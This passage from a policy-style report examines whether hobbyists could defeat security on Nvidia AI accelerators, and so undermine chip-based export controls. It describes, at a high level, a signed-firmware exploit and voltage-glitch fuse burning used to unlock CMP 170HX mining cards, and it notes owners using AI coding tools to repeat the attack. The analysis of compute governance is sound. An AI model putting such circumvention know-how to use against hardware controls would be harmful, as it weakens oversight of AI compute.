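- INCIBE's *CVE-2021-23219* (2021), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, covers a related but milder flaw. It names Nvidia's DGX-1 and DGX-2, complete AI servers that use the P100 and its successor, the V100.

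These lists are not fully reliable. INCIBE's list includes the DGX Station A100, an Ampere machine, although Nvidia said that generation was not affected. The other list includes several server cards from about 2011, perhaps because their model numbers begin with the same letter as those of the affected cards. The hackers demonstrated their attack on a console processor, and the evidence that it affects server cards comes from the product lists.

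Even so, this is good evidence that console research can apply to server chips that share parts with consoles. In 2019 a P100 cost thousands of dollars and a Switch cost about $300, and hackers could learn about the P100's security processor by attacking the Switch. In the earlier formula, *q* for the shared part depended on how many people were attacking the Switch.

Hobbyists have publicly broken the security of some data-center accelerators made before 2020. They may not have done so for Ampere and later generations, although open work on the A100-based mining card in 2026 makes this less certain for Ampere.

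Nvidia launched the A100 in May 2020, after the hackers had finished their work but before they published it. As with Apple and checkm8, it isn't clear whether Nvidia already knew of the flaw. hexkyz and SciresM mention a 2016 talk in which an Nvidia engineer discussed moving the company's future security hardware to RISC-V, an openly published processor design. Changes like this would make the Switch hackers' findings less applicable to Nvidia's newer chips.

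### Gaming cards and feature locks

GeForce owners have broken restrictions too, mostly to get more speed. Every graphics card has a BIOS, a small piece of firmware that sets limits on power, voltage and fan speed. Owners edited it freely until the GeForce 900 series, when Nvidia began using Falcon to check the BIOS's signature and stop a card from starting with unauthorised firmware. These checks largely prevented owners from editing the BIOS for most of a decade.

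In August 2023, two people known on the TechPowerUp forums as Veii and Kefinator released separate tools that got round the checks. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA BIOS Signature Lock Broken, vBIOS Modding and Crossflash Enabled* (2023) describes two results:

- On cards up to the RTX 20 series, owners could install a BIOS that they had modified themselves.
- On cards up to the RTX 4090, the newest at the time, owners could install an unmodified BIOS made for a different card. This was less of a break, because Nvidia's signature remained intact.

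On newer cards, the signature check still held, but a weaker check that matched the BIOS to the card failed. An owner could install a more expensive model's BIOS to get its higher power limit, but could not install a BIOS they had modified.

The two developers posted instructions and answered questions in open threads, and TechPowerUp inspected both tools for malware. Its article doesn't mention any data-center cards, but forum users discussed modified firmware for the P100, a server card from a generation between the GeForce 900 and RTX 20 series, so there was at least some interest in such cards.

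Other projects brought data-center functions to consumer cards. Nvidia reserves GPU sharing, which lets several virtual machines use one card, for its professional products. In 2021 a free project called vgpu_unlock made Nvidia's sharing software accept many GeForce cards. Nvidia also restricts direct transfer, in which cards exchange data without going through the computer's main memory. In 2024 George Hotz's company, tiny corp, enabled direct transfer on the RTX 4090 by modifying Nvidia's published driver code.

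Nvidia enforced these feature locks in software on the host computer, which the owner controls, so neither project had to forge a signature or tamper with the root of trust. Their success is a reason to distrust any government control that runs on the host, but it is much weaker evidence against controls inside the chip.

These projects also help explain why the people involved didn't attack server cards. They wanted functions that an A100 or H100 already has, so owners of those chips would gain nothing from the same unlock.

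### Home builders

People who put server chips in home computers have the right hardware and are happy to write about it. The German buyer's Hopper machine had been through two cooling conversions and reported GPU temperatures of 16 million degrees. He designed a new frame and cooling parts and soldered replacement components onto the board. He spent about a week looking for a driver setting that would let the GPUs start without their high-speed link, and found it on Reddit. When he published the story, a reader said they had needed the same information.

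Other owners described similar finds in response. One paid €1,400 for a used server without knowing what was in it and found a V100, which sold for €1,600. Another bought several older Nvidia server cards for $150 each and later sold one for $400.

Hobbyists who run data-center accelerators at home look quite like an early hacking community. They share fixes, reuse fixes from strangers, and can get a bargain by buying a broken machine. But they want large amounts of fast memory to run language models, and the chips allow that without any unlocking, so most of what they publish is about cooling, power supplies and drivers.

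### The repair trade in China

Chinese repair shops probably handle more advanced accelerators than any hobbyist group. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report, says about a dozen small companies offered repairs, mainly of H100s but also of A100s and other chips. The United States banned H100 sales to China before the chip launched, so officially there should have been few to repair.

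One firm had repaired gaming cards for 15 years before it moved into AI chips in late 2024. Notebookcheck's *Gray-market repairs for banned Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs surge in China* says the firm repaired up to 500 AI chips a month and tested them in a room with 256 servers. A second firm, which used to rent out GPUs, repaired up to 200 a month, according to The Decoder's *Reuters says at least a dozen Shenzhen firms repair banned Nvidia H100*. If both kept up those peak rates, together they would repair 8,400 chips a year.

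The work takes skill. Notebookcheck lists jobs from resoldering connections to replacing the stacks of high-speed memory beside the processor, at about $1,400 to $2,800 per card. Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), based on visits to people in the trade, describes shops that salvage valuable chips from dead boards and modify them by hand. People who can do this already have much of the equipment and experience needed for physical attacks such as fault injection. They also have dead boards to practice on without risking a working card.

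Repair shops have few reasons to publish their methods, however. Their business depends on those methods, and their customers own chips that US law bars them from having. Repair also doesn't require breaking the root of trust, because a customer whose chip has a failed memory stack wants that chip working again with its original firmware.

A location check or a licence could change this quickly. If smuggled chips stopped working unless they passed a location check, the repair shops' existing customers would want the check removed. The shops would then have skill, hardware and a paying market, and would probably behave like piracy businesses.

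Some Chinese researchers have restricted chips as well. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 of them between July 2025 and January 2026 for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 per chip. These buyers could study the hardware and publish their results. But most of the institutions have ties to the government and the defence industry, which might prefer to keep a serious flaw secret.

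### How the groups score

The table applies the five marks of a community to each group. "Unclear" means that the evidence doesn't settle the point either way.

| Group | Documents | Tools | Public talks | Others repeat results | Newcomers | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouveau developers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nvidia graphics cards, to write a driver |
| Switch hackers studying Falcon | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the Switch in general | Yes | Yes | A console, though server cards shared the part |
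| GeForce BIOS modders | Yes, in forum threads | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Mostly as users | Power and speed limits on gaming cards |
| GPU-sharing and direct-transfer projects | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Feature locks in host software |
| Home builders | Yes, as build logs | A few | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Getting server chips to run at home |
| Chinese repair shops | Little | Little | Little | Unclear | Unclear | Broken A100s and H100s |

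The researchers who worked on Falcon, a little-known processor in the Switch, score highest for security work. Hexkyz and SciresM, and separately vbe0201, report that several people found the same flaws independently. The hackers kept their notes on a public wiki. Newcomers then wrote an assembler, a partial emulator and an add-on for a popular code-analysis program. One of them, vbe0201, wrote the first two and later published the explainer for beginners.

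Home builders are the closest thing to a community around Hopper itself. They have the boards, document what they learn and attract new people as used servers get cheaper. The main thing they lack is a reason to break Hopper's security protections.

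## What happened when a card with the A100 die became cheap?

Hobbyists formed an open community around the A100's die once they could buy it for $100 to $200 in the CMP 170HX, a card that Nvidia released in 2021 for mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Nvidia had disabled most of the card's memory and slowed its arithmetic. In 2026 owners restored most of the memory and speed, first with software and later by fault injection. They were attacking feature locks on an old design, which is a different task from faking an attestation or defeating a licence on a current chip.

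### What Nvidia locked

According to *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card* (Kate, 2026), Nvidia has used the A100's die, called GA100, in almost 20 products. Ethereum mining needs a small amount of very fast memory and hardly any of the arithmetic that AI and science depend on. Nvidia could therefore sell miners a card that mined quickly but was nearly useless to anyone who might otherwise buy an A100.

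An owner's long review, *All GB/s without FLOPS*, has test logs from October 2023 and describes most of the restrictions:

- **Memory.** The card came in versions with 8 GB and 10 GB of usable memory, although both contained far more.
- **Arithmetic.** Nvidia slowed one instruction, which multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Nearly all AI and scientific software relies on it, and mining doesn't.
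- **Compute blocks.** The die has 128 of these units, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors. The mining card had 70 switched on and a retail A100 has 108.
- **Connections.** The link to the host computer was very slow, and there was no fast link to other cards.

The arithmetic lock cut the card's speed in FP32, the ordinary 32-bit number format, to one thirty-second of what the hardware should reach. The reviewer measured 0.39 TFLOPS (trillion operations per second) and noted that a graphics card from 15 years earlier was faster. Each of the card's 70 compute blocks has 64 FP32 units, and each unit can do a multiplication and an addition in every clock cycle. Without the lock, at 1.41 billion cycles per second, the card should reach 70 × 64 × 2 × 1.41 billion operations per second, or about 12.6 TFLOPS.

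### An owner's verdict in 2023

Tyson (2021), in *Nvidia CMP 170HX cryptomining flagship listed at US$4,500*, reported an early listing of the card at that price in October 2021. Ethereum stopped using miners in September 2022, and by the time of the owner's review, cards from closed mining farms were selling for $400 to $500 in China.

The reviewer wanted the card for physics simulations, many of which depend more on fast memory than on fast arithmetic. With advice from the author of a fluid simulation program, the reviewer changed two lines of its code so it no longer used the slowed instruction. The program then ran at 90% of the speed of a real A100. The workaround left every lock in place. It also didn't help people using ready-made software, because they would have had to change the standard libraries as well.

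The reviewer took the card apart and found that its circuit board was almost identical to the 40 GB A100's. Leaked circuit diagrams for the A100 matched it so well that the reviewer used them to repair a broken mining card. The reviewer also suggests that A100 owners planning a risky modification practise on a cheap CMP 170HX first. Hobbyists had used the Switch in the same way, to study a security processor that Nvidia also put in its server cards.

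The reviewer thought owners were unlikely to get around the locks with a modified BIOS, because Nvidia signs the firmware. This was a sensible view in 2023, and in a narrow sense it was correct. The people who later unlocked the card found a mistake in code that Nvidia had already signed, so they didn't need to forge its signature.

### The handbook

By June 2026 owners also had a shared handbook, 170th Street. It covers the card's hardware, setup, performance, physical modifications and use for AI. A section on security research covers firmware signing and possible ways to remove the arithmetic lock. The handbook's stated goals are to make discarded mining hardware useful again and eventually to unlock the whole die. Anyone is welcome to contribute, even in small ways.

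The handbook shows that people had organised around this goal before they knew how to reach it. 170th Street's contributors, unlike the home builders who run Hopper servers, had a lock to remove, and their plan included the security research.

### The software unlock

Kate credits earlier work by Jon Pry, whose paper *A Canary in the Crypto Mine: Defeating Stack Protection in a GPU Secure Coprocessor* apparently dates from June 2026. Stack protection stops a program when a memory error is about to let an attacker take it over. The coprocessor is the small security processor inside the GPU, a descendant of the Falcon that Switch hackers had studied.

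Most owners used cmpunlocker, a tool by Amogh Munikote. *NVIDIA CMP 170HX* (Popular AI, 2026) describes it as a reversible patch to Nvidia's Linux driver that needs no soldering. The patch raises the card's memory from 8 GB to 64 GB and restores much of the lost arithmetic speed.

In one of the first detailed tests, in July 2026, somebody rented eight unlocked cards. Another owner reposted the results in *Cheaper way to go 1T vram(170hx + 4 sparks)*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum. FP32 speed had risen from 0.39 to 12.6 TFLOPS, exactly what 70 blocks should deliver. Each card passed a check of its full 64 GB of memory. Together they ran GLM-5.2, a language model with 744 billion parameters, at about 30 tokens (word fragments) per second. Some locks remained, since 8-bit arithmetic and the link to the host computer were still slow.

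Forum members checked one another's numbers. One argued that the card was a bad buy and posted a table of estimates, including 2.5 to 4 tokens per second for a model with 70 billion parameters. Another replied with a measurement of 27.3 tokens per second on a single card and suspected that an AI had written the table.

Interest then spread beyond the owners. LTT Labs, the testing arm of the YouTube channel Linus Tech Tips, covered the card and cmpunlocker on 12 September. The next day, Petri Krohn spoke in Darmstadt at an event held by the Chaos Computer Club, the German hackers' association. In the talk, *FACEB13D exploit*, Krohn (2026) said that his group had unlocked 64 GB and 200 TFLOPS. He said Nvidia had protected test versions of its firmware poorly, so the group could read code that was meant to be secret. That code contained a memory-handling mistake that let the group take control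 of a program Nvidia had signed.

This matters more than the earlier GeForce projects, which only had to defeat software on the owner's computer. Krohn's group got past a lock enforced by the chip's own security processor, on a generation that Nvidia had said was free of the older Falcon flaws. The mistake was in signed code, not the Boot ROM, so Nvidia can fix it in later firmware. But an owner who prefers the flawed version has no reason to install the fix unless the hardware blocks the old version.

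### Firmware or fuses?

Accounts disagree about what enforced the card's limits. Krohn blamed firmware, because the same limits appeared when his group loaded the mining card's firmware onto an engineering sample of the A100. He concluded that they did not come from fuses or defects on the die. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM* also attributed the limits to firmware in August, but Kate describes them as set by fuses.

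Both are partly right. Krohn's experiment shows that the firmware is enough to impose the limits on a die that doesn't otherwise have them. It doesn't rule out a second lock beneath the firmware on the mining card, because the group tested the firmware on a different product. Kate later found such a lock. The software unlock stopped at 64 GB and 70 compute blocks, and on most of her cards, fuses disabled additional memory and compute blocks.

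Reports also differ on the 10 GB version. An article on the Russian site iXBT, *Старенькие майнинговые карты Nvidia CMP 170HX взлетели в цене на порядок* (MPAK, 2026), says it becomes an 80 GB card. Tom's Hardware puts it at 40 GB, and Kate says the package holds only about 40 GB. According to Popular AI, the higher figure may come from an experimental setting that made the card report 80 GB, though programs hung or failed when they used more than about 40 GB. The version with less advertised memory was therefore the better one to buy.

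It is less clear why Nvidia sold these dies as mining cards. Tom's Hardware says the dies had failed the quality requirements for the A100, and one member of the Nvidia forum guessed the same. Yet most of the cards Kate examined had a full 80 GB of working memory, and her unlocked cards had about 120 to 126 working compute blocks, well above the A100's 108. Some may have failed other tests, such as power consumption. But at least part of the restriction was a commercial choice, which left owners with working hardware worth recovering.

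### What the unlock did to the price

The card did not stay cheap for long:

- **Before the unlock (2026):** MPAK gives $100 to $200 on second-hand markets. Two members of the Nvidia forum remembered $150 and $200.
- **The day the unlock became known:** $600, according to a forum member. Another had heard of many buyers who paid $500 to $600 on Alibaba and then got messages from the sellers telling them to pay double or cancel.
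- **Summer 2026:** One forum member paid about $1,100 each for ten cards after hesitating for a week. Another saw an average of $1,300 or more on eBay.
- **8 August:** MPAK reports $1,500 to $2,200 for cards that nobody had unlocked yet, so buyers were still gambling on how much memory would work.
- **12 November:** $2,500, according to Tom's Hardware's *Techie uses voltage glitching hack to turn $2,500 Nvidia 8GB cryptomining GPU*.

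Tom's Hardware still called the CMP 170HX a $250 card in its August headline. That was probably the price before the unlock, since MPAK had reported much higher prices ten days earlier.

The November article compares the $2,500 card with a $20,000 A100, which makes the card look like a better bargain than it was. Used A100s had sold for less than $5,000 in April, although prices may well have risen since.

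The unlock's success also made further research more expensive. Ruining a card cost about $150 in early 2026 and more than ten times that by November. The card had already been cheap for years before anyone published an unlock, so the low price alone does not explain why the unlock came when it did.

### The GeForce unlocks of October

In October 2026, modders removed a different lock from Nvidia's gaming cards. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 20, 30, and 40-series GPUs hacked* reports that Nvidia had halved the speed at which these cards multiply matrices of 16-bit numbers when the running total is kept in 32 bits for accuracy. AI software uses this operation heavily. Nvidia's professional Turing and Ampere cards don't have the limit.

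Three separate projects offered unlocks, using what Tom's Hardware calls a firmware exploit. The unlocks doubled the peak rate on the RTX 4090 and made matrix arithmetic on the RTX 3090 Ti up to 80% faster. Owners gained less in practice. Image generation and the processing of long prompts could speed up, but chatbots produced text at about the same rate as before, because that rate depends on how fast the card can read its memory.

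The newest of these cards, the RTX 40 series, came out in 2022, the same year as Hopper, so the October result is some evidence that Nvidia's firmware locks remained breakable after Ampere. It is weak evidence about Hopper itself, because Hopper uses a different die and these projects did not target it.

### Fault injection against the fuses

On 10 November 2026, a hardware researcher who publishes as Kate described how she got past the remaining locks. She disturbed the die's power supply, causing its fuse controller (the circuit that reads and sets the fuses) to make a mistake, which let her burn fuses that Nvidia had meant to keep out of reach. *An $8 Hack Unleashes 80GB On NVIDIA's 8GB Mining GPU* (Leong, 2026) puts the cost of her custom circuit board at $8 to $10. Huang's board for the first Xbox had cost about $50.

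A weakness in the design made fault injection more useful. A burnt fuse can't be restored, so Kate argues that burning one should only add restrictions, but burning certain fuses on this die removes restrictions. If Nvidia had followed her rule, an attacker with full control of the fuse controller could have damaged the card or locked it further, but could not have permanently unlocked it.

Nine of the ten 8 GB cards Kate examined had 80 GB of usable memory, and the tenth had 64 GB. According to Popular AI, she wrote and read data across the available memory and ran AI models on the cards, so she did not rely on the size the cards reported. Ten cards is a small sample, so even if they were chosen at random, the share of all 8 GB cards with 80 GB of usable memory could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

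She also connected two of her cards with Nvidia's fast link, which Nvidia had disabled on the mining card. Popular AI warns that other owners may need extra work on the circuit board and more software to do the same.

| 8 GB mining card | As sold | Software unlock | Fault injection | Retail A100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usable memory | 8 GB | 64 GB | 80 GB on nine of ten cards | 40 or 80 GB |
| Compute blocks | 70 | 70 | About 120 to 126 | 108 |
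| FP32 speed (TFLOPS) | 0.39 | 12.6 | 22.8 | About 19.5 |
| FP16 speed without matrix units (TFLOPS) | 42 to 50 | 50.1 | 85.9 | 72.5 |
| Can the owner undo it? | – | Yes | No | – |

Kate's card beat the A100 by 18% in this test of FP16, a 16-bit format common in AI. Most of the lead is because the card she tested had 124 working blocks, 15% more than the A100's 108. The software unlock hardly changed the card's FP16 result, because Nvidia had never slowed this kind of FP16 arithmetic.

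The evidence still doesn't support the claim that the card is "faster than an A100." Amir (2026) points out in *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* that the claim rests on a single benchmark. That benchmark also leaves out the Tensor Cores, the matrix-multiplication units that do most of the computation in AI.

The Tensor Cores explain why other published figures are so much higher. The July tester used them to measure 162.7 TFLOPS in FP16. Krohn's 200 TFLOPS is close to the theoretical maximum of about 202 for 70 blocks, based on Nvidia's rating of 312 TFLOPS for the A100's 108 blocks. The Tensor Cores don't explain the 94 TFLOPS that one outlet gave for the card in FP32. Even with all 128 blocks working, the die could reach only about 23 TFLOPS at that clock speed. The owner's 12.6 TFLOPS is the most reliable FP32 figure for a card with the software unlock.

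### Who repeated it, and with what help?

Other people repeated Kate's result within days. Popular AI reports that a developer called dalzyu adapted the attack to a cheap hobby circuit board. On 15 November, a hobbyist posting as NolmerPortion reported 80 GB and 126 compute blocks after nearly 15 hours of work. More owners reported successes later that month, and some reported failures while setting the fuses. Leong warns that a mistake can destroy the card. Failures may be more common than the posts suggest, since people who ruin a $2,500 card may be less likely to post about it.

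NolmerPortion had help from AI coding tools. On the Nvidia forum, a member describes someone who couldn't code and had Anthropic's Claude get a large DeepSeek model running on four unlocked cards. The work took a few days, and the model ran at 98 tokens per second. In both cases people used AI to repeat or exploit what others had found. It is unclear how much AI helped anyone find the flaws. But if AI tools let less skilled owners repeat a difficult hardware attack, more people will probably use a published method than did in the days of the Xbox.

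When Munikote, a central member, stopped working on cmpunlocker in late November, others carried on with their own versions. By then the group had all five marks of a hobbyist community: a handbook and a wiki, shared tools, a public talk, independent repetition of its work, and a steady supply of newcomers. No other group working on a data-center die had combined these with an effort to break the chip's locks.

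### What Nvidia was told

Kate told Nvidia's product security team about the flaw before she published. It isn't clear how much time the company had, or what it did with the warning.

She says she went public because another security researcher had independently discovered the same vulnerability and because she thought publication was in the public interest. Temkin gave similar reasons for publishing the Switch flaw. In both cases, a second discovery made silence less useful because the discoverer could no longer control who knew about the flaw.

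Nvidia has few options for the cards it has already sold. It can change its drivers to block the software unlock, and Popular AI advises owners to check which driver versions the tool supports before they update. The fuse flaw is in the silicon, so an update probably can't remove it and certainly can't restore a fuse that an owner has burnt.

### What was and was not broken

Owners broke feature locks on a 2021 card whose die Nvidia had launched in 2020. They also broke some of the underlying mechanisms, which matters more to anyone planning government controls. Krohn's group took over signed code on the security processor. Kate gained control of the fuses, which she notes Nvidia uses for security features as well as for dividing one die into several products.

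Leong writes that Kate's attack temporarily bypasses secure boot. Kate herself describes it more narrowly, as a flaw that lets somebody burn arbitrary fuses. Control over fuses might well lead to a deeper break on this die, but she demonstrated only more memory, more compute blocks and a faster link.

Kate worked on mining cards, but the flaw is in the GA100 die, so A100s presumably have it too. When she published, the A100 had been on sale for about six and a half years with no public reports of a flaw in its fuse controller, which misleadingly suggested that the controller was secure.

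The mining card had no attestation to defeat, because Nvidia's monitoring service doesn't offer it on chips this old. To fake a signed statement, an attacker would need to extract a chip's secret key or control the code that does the measuring, and getting extra memory requires neither.

A licence that the owner has to renew would also be harder to defeat. Nvidia set the mining card's locks once, at the factory, and had no further contact with the card, so an owner only had to get past them once. The issuer of a renewable licence could refuse to renew it for a chip that behaved oddly, and could require newer firmware before renewing. The owner would have to stop the chip from checking its licence at all, or keep deceiving the issuer. But such a licence would still depend on signed code and probably on fuses, and hobbyists defeated Nvidia's version of both on this die.

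Ordinary feature locks have already served as export controls. In 2022, to comply with US rules, Nvidia began selling the A800 in China. It is a version of the A100 with slower links between chips. If Nvidia enforced that limit the same way as the mining card's limit, an owner might be able to remove it by soldering.

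## Is price the reason, or are motive, access and law?

The CMP 170HX mining card was cheap, but it also had locks that its owners badly wanted to remove. Its story therefore doesn't show that price is what keeps hobbyists away from other accelerators. There are at least five possible explanations, and they predict different things:

1. Price. Hobbyists can't afford to ruin the chips. Hacking should then start whenever a chip gets cheap, whether or not it has locks.
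2. Scarcity and restricted sale. Few single chips reach the open market. Chips that companies only rent out should then attract software research but no physical research.
3. Lack of motive. An H100 comes with little locked that its owner wants. Hobbyists should then leave unlocked chips alone even at $100.
4. Technical barriers, such as server boards, cooling and secret documentation. People should then buy the chips, try to break them and give up.
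5. Law and contract. Research should then pick up when the law allows it, and come mostly from people whom the law protects.

### What ten dead chips cost

Physical research ruins hardware. Using up ten of the mining cards at $250 each, roughly their price before the unlock, would cost $2,500. Using up ten new H100s at about $30,000 each would cost $300,000. Nvidia publishes no list price for the H100, but *Data Center GPU Prices* (Laurent, 2026) cites estimates of $25,000 to $31,000 from August 2026. A hundred hobbyists splitting the bill would each pay $25 for the mining cards or $3,000 for the H100s.

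The calculation also has to include what owners gain from an unlock. If each card costs *p*, the research destroys *n* cards, and an unlock adds *g* to the value of every card, the gains cover the cost of the destroyed cards once owners have unlocked *np*/*g* cards.

| | Price | Bill for ten | Gain per card | Cards needed to cover the bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMP 170HX | $250 | $2,500 | About $850 | 3 |
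| H100 as sold | $30,000 | $300,000 | At most about $2,700 | 110 |
| H100 that won't run without a licence | $30,000 | $300,000 | Up to $30,000 | 10 |

The $850 is the difference between $250 and the $1,100 that one buyer paid per card in summer 2026. The H100's die has 144 compute blocks, and Nvidia switches on 132 of them in the server version. Switching on the other 12 would add at most 9% more compute, and some of them are probably faulty. The last row is hypothetical because no H100 needs a licence to run today.

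The number of cards owners would have to unlock depends on the gain as a share of the price, because the price itself cancels out. If H100s sold for $250, the extra 9% would be worth about $23, and owners would still have to unlock 110 of them. Price does determine how much money someone has to risk at the start, which matters a great deal to a hobbyist and much less to a company.

This calculation leaves out curiosity as a motive. Huang opened the first Xbox largely to see how it worked, and for someone like him, cost is the main obstacle. The figure of ten units is also only an assumption, since software research may destroy none and a repair shop can practise on dead boards.

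### How long until a generation gets cheap?

Nvidia launched the V100 in 2017. Hackaday's *Getting A Proprietary-Bus GPU Onto PCIe Enables Cheaper Local LLMs, For Now* (2026) reports that by May 2026 a 16 GB V100 server module cost about $100, and an adapter to fit it into an ordinary PC cost another $100. IntuitionLabs' *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (2026) collects asking prices and estimates for the other chips.

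| Chip | Launch | Used price in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| V100, 16 GB server module | 2017 | About $100 |
| V100, 32 GB card | 2018 | $530 to $1,200 |
| A100, 40 GB | 2020 | $2,000 to $4,000 from individuals, about $7,800 refurbished |
| H100 | 2022 | $15,000 to $28,000 |

These prices are rough because IntuitionLabs could not retrieve completed eBay sales and relied heavily on forum posts, and its H100 range is an unverified estimate from a marketplace. Barkr, which values chips for lenders, gives much higher figures in *GPU Resale vs Rental* (2026): $10,000 to $15,000 for an A100 and $25,000 to $30,000 for an H100. Businesses that want tested hardware with a warranty probably pay more than people buying from strangers on a forum.

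The V100 took eight or nine years to fall to about $500, roughly the price of a console. If that is what a hobbyist can spend and later chips follow the same schedule, the A100 would become affordable around 2029, the H100 around 2031, and Blackwell, which dates from 2024, around 2033.

The A100 could take longer to fall to $500. *Доходность выше, чем у Bitcoin. ИИ-ускорители Nvidia B200 сейчас продаются дороже* (MPAK, 2026) cites figures from the research firm Silicon Data that put the A100 at 25% of its original price after just over six years. Its price has therefore halved about every three years, and at that rate a $2,500 A100 would not reach $500 until about 2034.

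The V100 may have become cheap fairly suddenly, when cloud companies stopped using it. Microsoft's Azure retired its V100 machines in September 2025, about seven and a half years after the chip's launch, according to Philpot's *Used GPUs for AI*. Azure had kept earlier generations for seven to nine years. A commenter on Tom's Hardware's *$200 'socketed' Nvidia AI GPU for servers hacked into a PCIe card* warns that the V100 will soon be unable to run up-to-date software, which presumably also holds its price down.

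Prices don't always fall, either. MPAK also reports that the B200, a Blackwell chip, sold in September 2026 for 58% more than at launch about a year earlier. Barkr's index of resale prices, which adjusts for the mix of chips sold, reached a record high in March 2026.

### Scarcity, and what renting changes

A hobbyist with enough money for one chip may still not find one for sale. MPAK writes that Nvidia has almost stopped making accelerators that it sells separately, and that its new products are usually whole servers costing millions of dollars. Laurent reports estimates of $3 million to $6.5 million for a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs.

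Used chips often come in bulk too. In October 2026 a dealer offered 9,600 A100s on eBay as a single lot for $59.7 million (Tom's Hardware, *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay*). That is at most about $6,200 per A100, since the lot also included racks and 4,200 other processors, but a buyer could not get just one. The mining card was much easier to get in small numbers. When Tyson reported on it in 2021, one shop in Dubai seemed to have 866 in stock.

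Google's TPUs were harder still to obtain, because for years customers could only rent them. Ghoshal (2026), in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*, reported in July that Google had begun selling the chips for use in customers' own buildings. But Google sells them as complete systems with software and networking, its cloud chief told investors in October (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*). A few TPUs may eventually be sold second-hand, though probably not for several years.

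Renting removes most of the cost. In mid-October 2026, an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in completed deals, and the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The two people who broke the Switch's security processor needed 300 to 400 hours of combined work. Renting an H100 for 400 hours at $2.74 would cost about $1,100, or less if the renter paid only for the hours when the chip was running.

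A renter can study Nvidia's driver, the firmware it loads and the messages a chip exchanges during attestation. The mining card's software unlock relied on a mistake in signed code, and a renter could look for similar mistakes. But a renter never touches the board, so they couldn't test for the mining card's fuse flaw.

If price were the main obstacle, cheap rental should have led many people to study H100 firmware openly, but none of the hobbyist groups described earlier does this. This is only weak evidence against the price explanation, because renting adds other obstacles. A renter has to give the chip back and so gains nothing lasting from unlocking it. Cloud providers also generally forbid customers to attack their equipment without permission.

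### Server boards, cooling and secret documentation

Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* points out that anyone who buys a used H100 also needs power, cooling, networking and the expertise to run it. The chip's server version draws up to 700 watts. Nvidia's eight-chip B200 server draws about 14.3 kilowatts, roughly what eight ordinary American household circuits can supply.

These difficulties keep people out, but they also lower prices. A forum member quoted by IntuitionLabs says that server-module A100s sell for as little as $2,500 because most people can't use them. Someone who can solve the socket and cooling problems can therefore buy one at a discount.

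Home builders have solved both problems for the V100. *Three 'e-waste' Nvidia V100s hit 100 tokens per second* (Downing, 2026) describes a computer with three of the chips that cost $1,042 in total. *Homelabber's $3,500 build straps four 32GB Nvidia V100s* (Downing, 2026), published a few days later, describes another builder who connected four 32 GB V100s to a small office PC for $3,500. The PC's standard start-up firmware supported only two such cards, so the builder replaced it. Custom ducts kept the cards cool.

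These people could solder and replace firmware, and they had data-center chips that cost a few hundred dollars each, but they used those skills to make the chips run. If price were the only obstacle, some of them should also have tried to break the V100's security.

Nvidia also sold the V100's die in a locked mining card, the CMP 100-210, with a very slow connection to the host computer and reduced speed for high-precision arithmetic. In 2024 a hobbyist in Hungary bought one for $160, tried to unlock it, and documented the attempt in a TechPowerUp forum thread, *Nvidia CMP 100-210 or 100HX (GV100 GPU)*. The hobbyist soldered in parts that were missing from the board, but the connection stayed slow. Changes to the board's settings and the BIOS didn't help either. The hobbyist gave up, blaming Falcon, the security processor that the Switch hackers had broken, and sold the card for $270.

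This case supports the motive and technical explanations, because the lock gave the owner a reason to try and the signed firmware then stopped the attempt. But hexkyz and SciresM had published their account of Falcon's flaws more than two years earlier, and nobody in the thread suggested using it. The owner may have lacked help from someone with the right skills and enough interest in an obscure card. The owner also had less to gain than a CMP 170HX owner did, because this card's ordinary arithmetic already ran at close to full speed.

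Secret documentation seems to slow hackers down more than it stops them. Nouveau's developers wrote their own documentation, and the Switch hackers broke Falcon without being able to read its Boot ROM.

### What the law allows

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 made it generally unlawful in the United States to circumvent technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Firmware is a copyrighted work, so the ban can apply to breaking the checks that protect it. The law includes some permanent exemptions, and the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary ones every three years, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2024) explains.

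Security researchers got a new temporary exemption from the DMCA in 2015. Rapid7's *New DMCA Exemption is a Positive Step for Security Researchers* (2015) quotes its main conditions: the researcher had to acquire the device lawfully, act solely for good-faith security research, and break no other law. The exemption covered only certain devices, mainly consumer products, voting machines, land vehicles and some medical implants, so a server accelerator would probably not have qualified.

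The rule has since become less restrictive. In 2018 the Library of Congress dropped the list of devices. In 2021 it removed the requirement to comply with all other laws, a change that the security company Rapid7 (2021) had proposed. Researchers can still be liable under those laws, but they no longer lose the exemption for breaking one. The 2024 rule renewed every earlier exemption that someone had asked to renew, according to Mondaq's *Final Rule Issued in the US Copyright Office's Ninth Triennial Section 1201*. The exemptions come up again in 2027.

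The Copyright Office also rejected a separate exemption for AI research in 2024. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes an official who said the proposed research was outside the scope of the ban. The request concerned the behaviour of AI models, so its denial has little relevance to someone who wants to test a chip.

An American who bought an A100 or H100 could therefore study its protections lawfully from the day it went on sale, at least as far as copyright law was concerned. The exemption suits a laboratory better than a hobbyist community, however:

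- It protects research into security flaws. Somebody who only wants more memory is not doing that.
- It covers the act of breaking a protection. The law separately bans distributing circumvention tools, and the three-yearly process can't lift that ban.
- On a machine that belongs to someone else, such as a rented server, the researcher needs the owner's or operator's permission.

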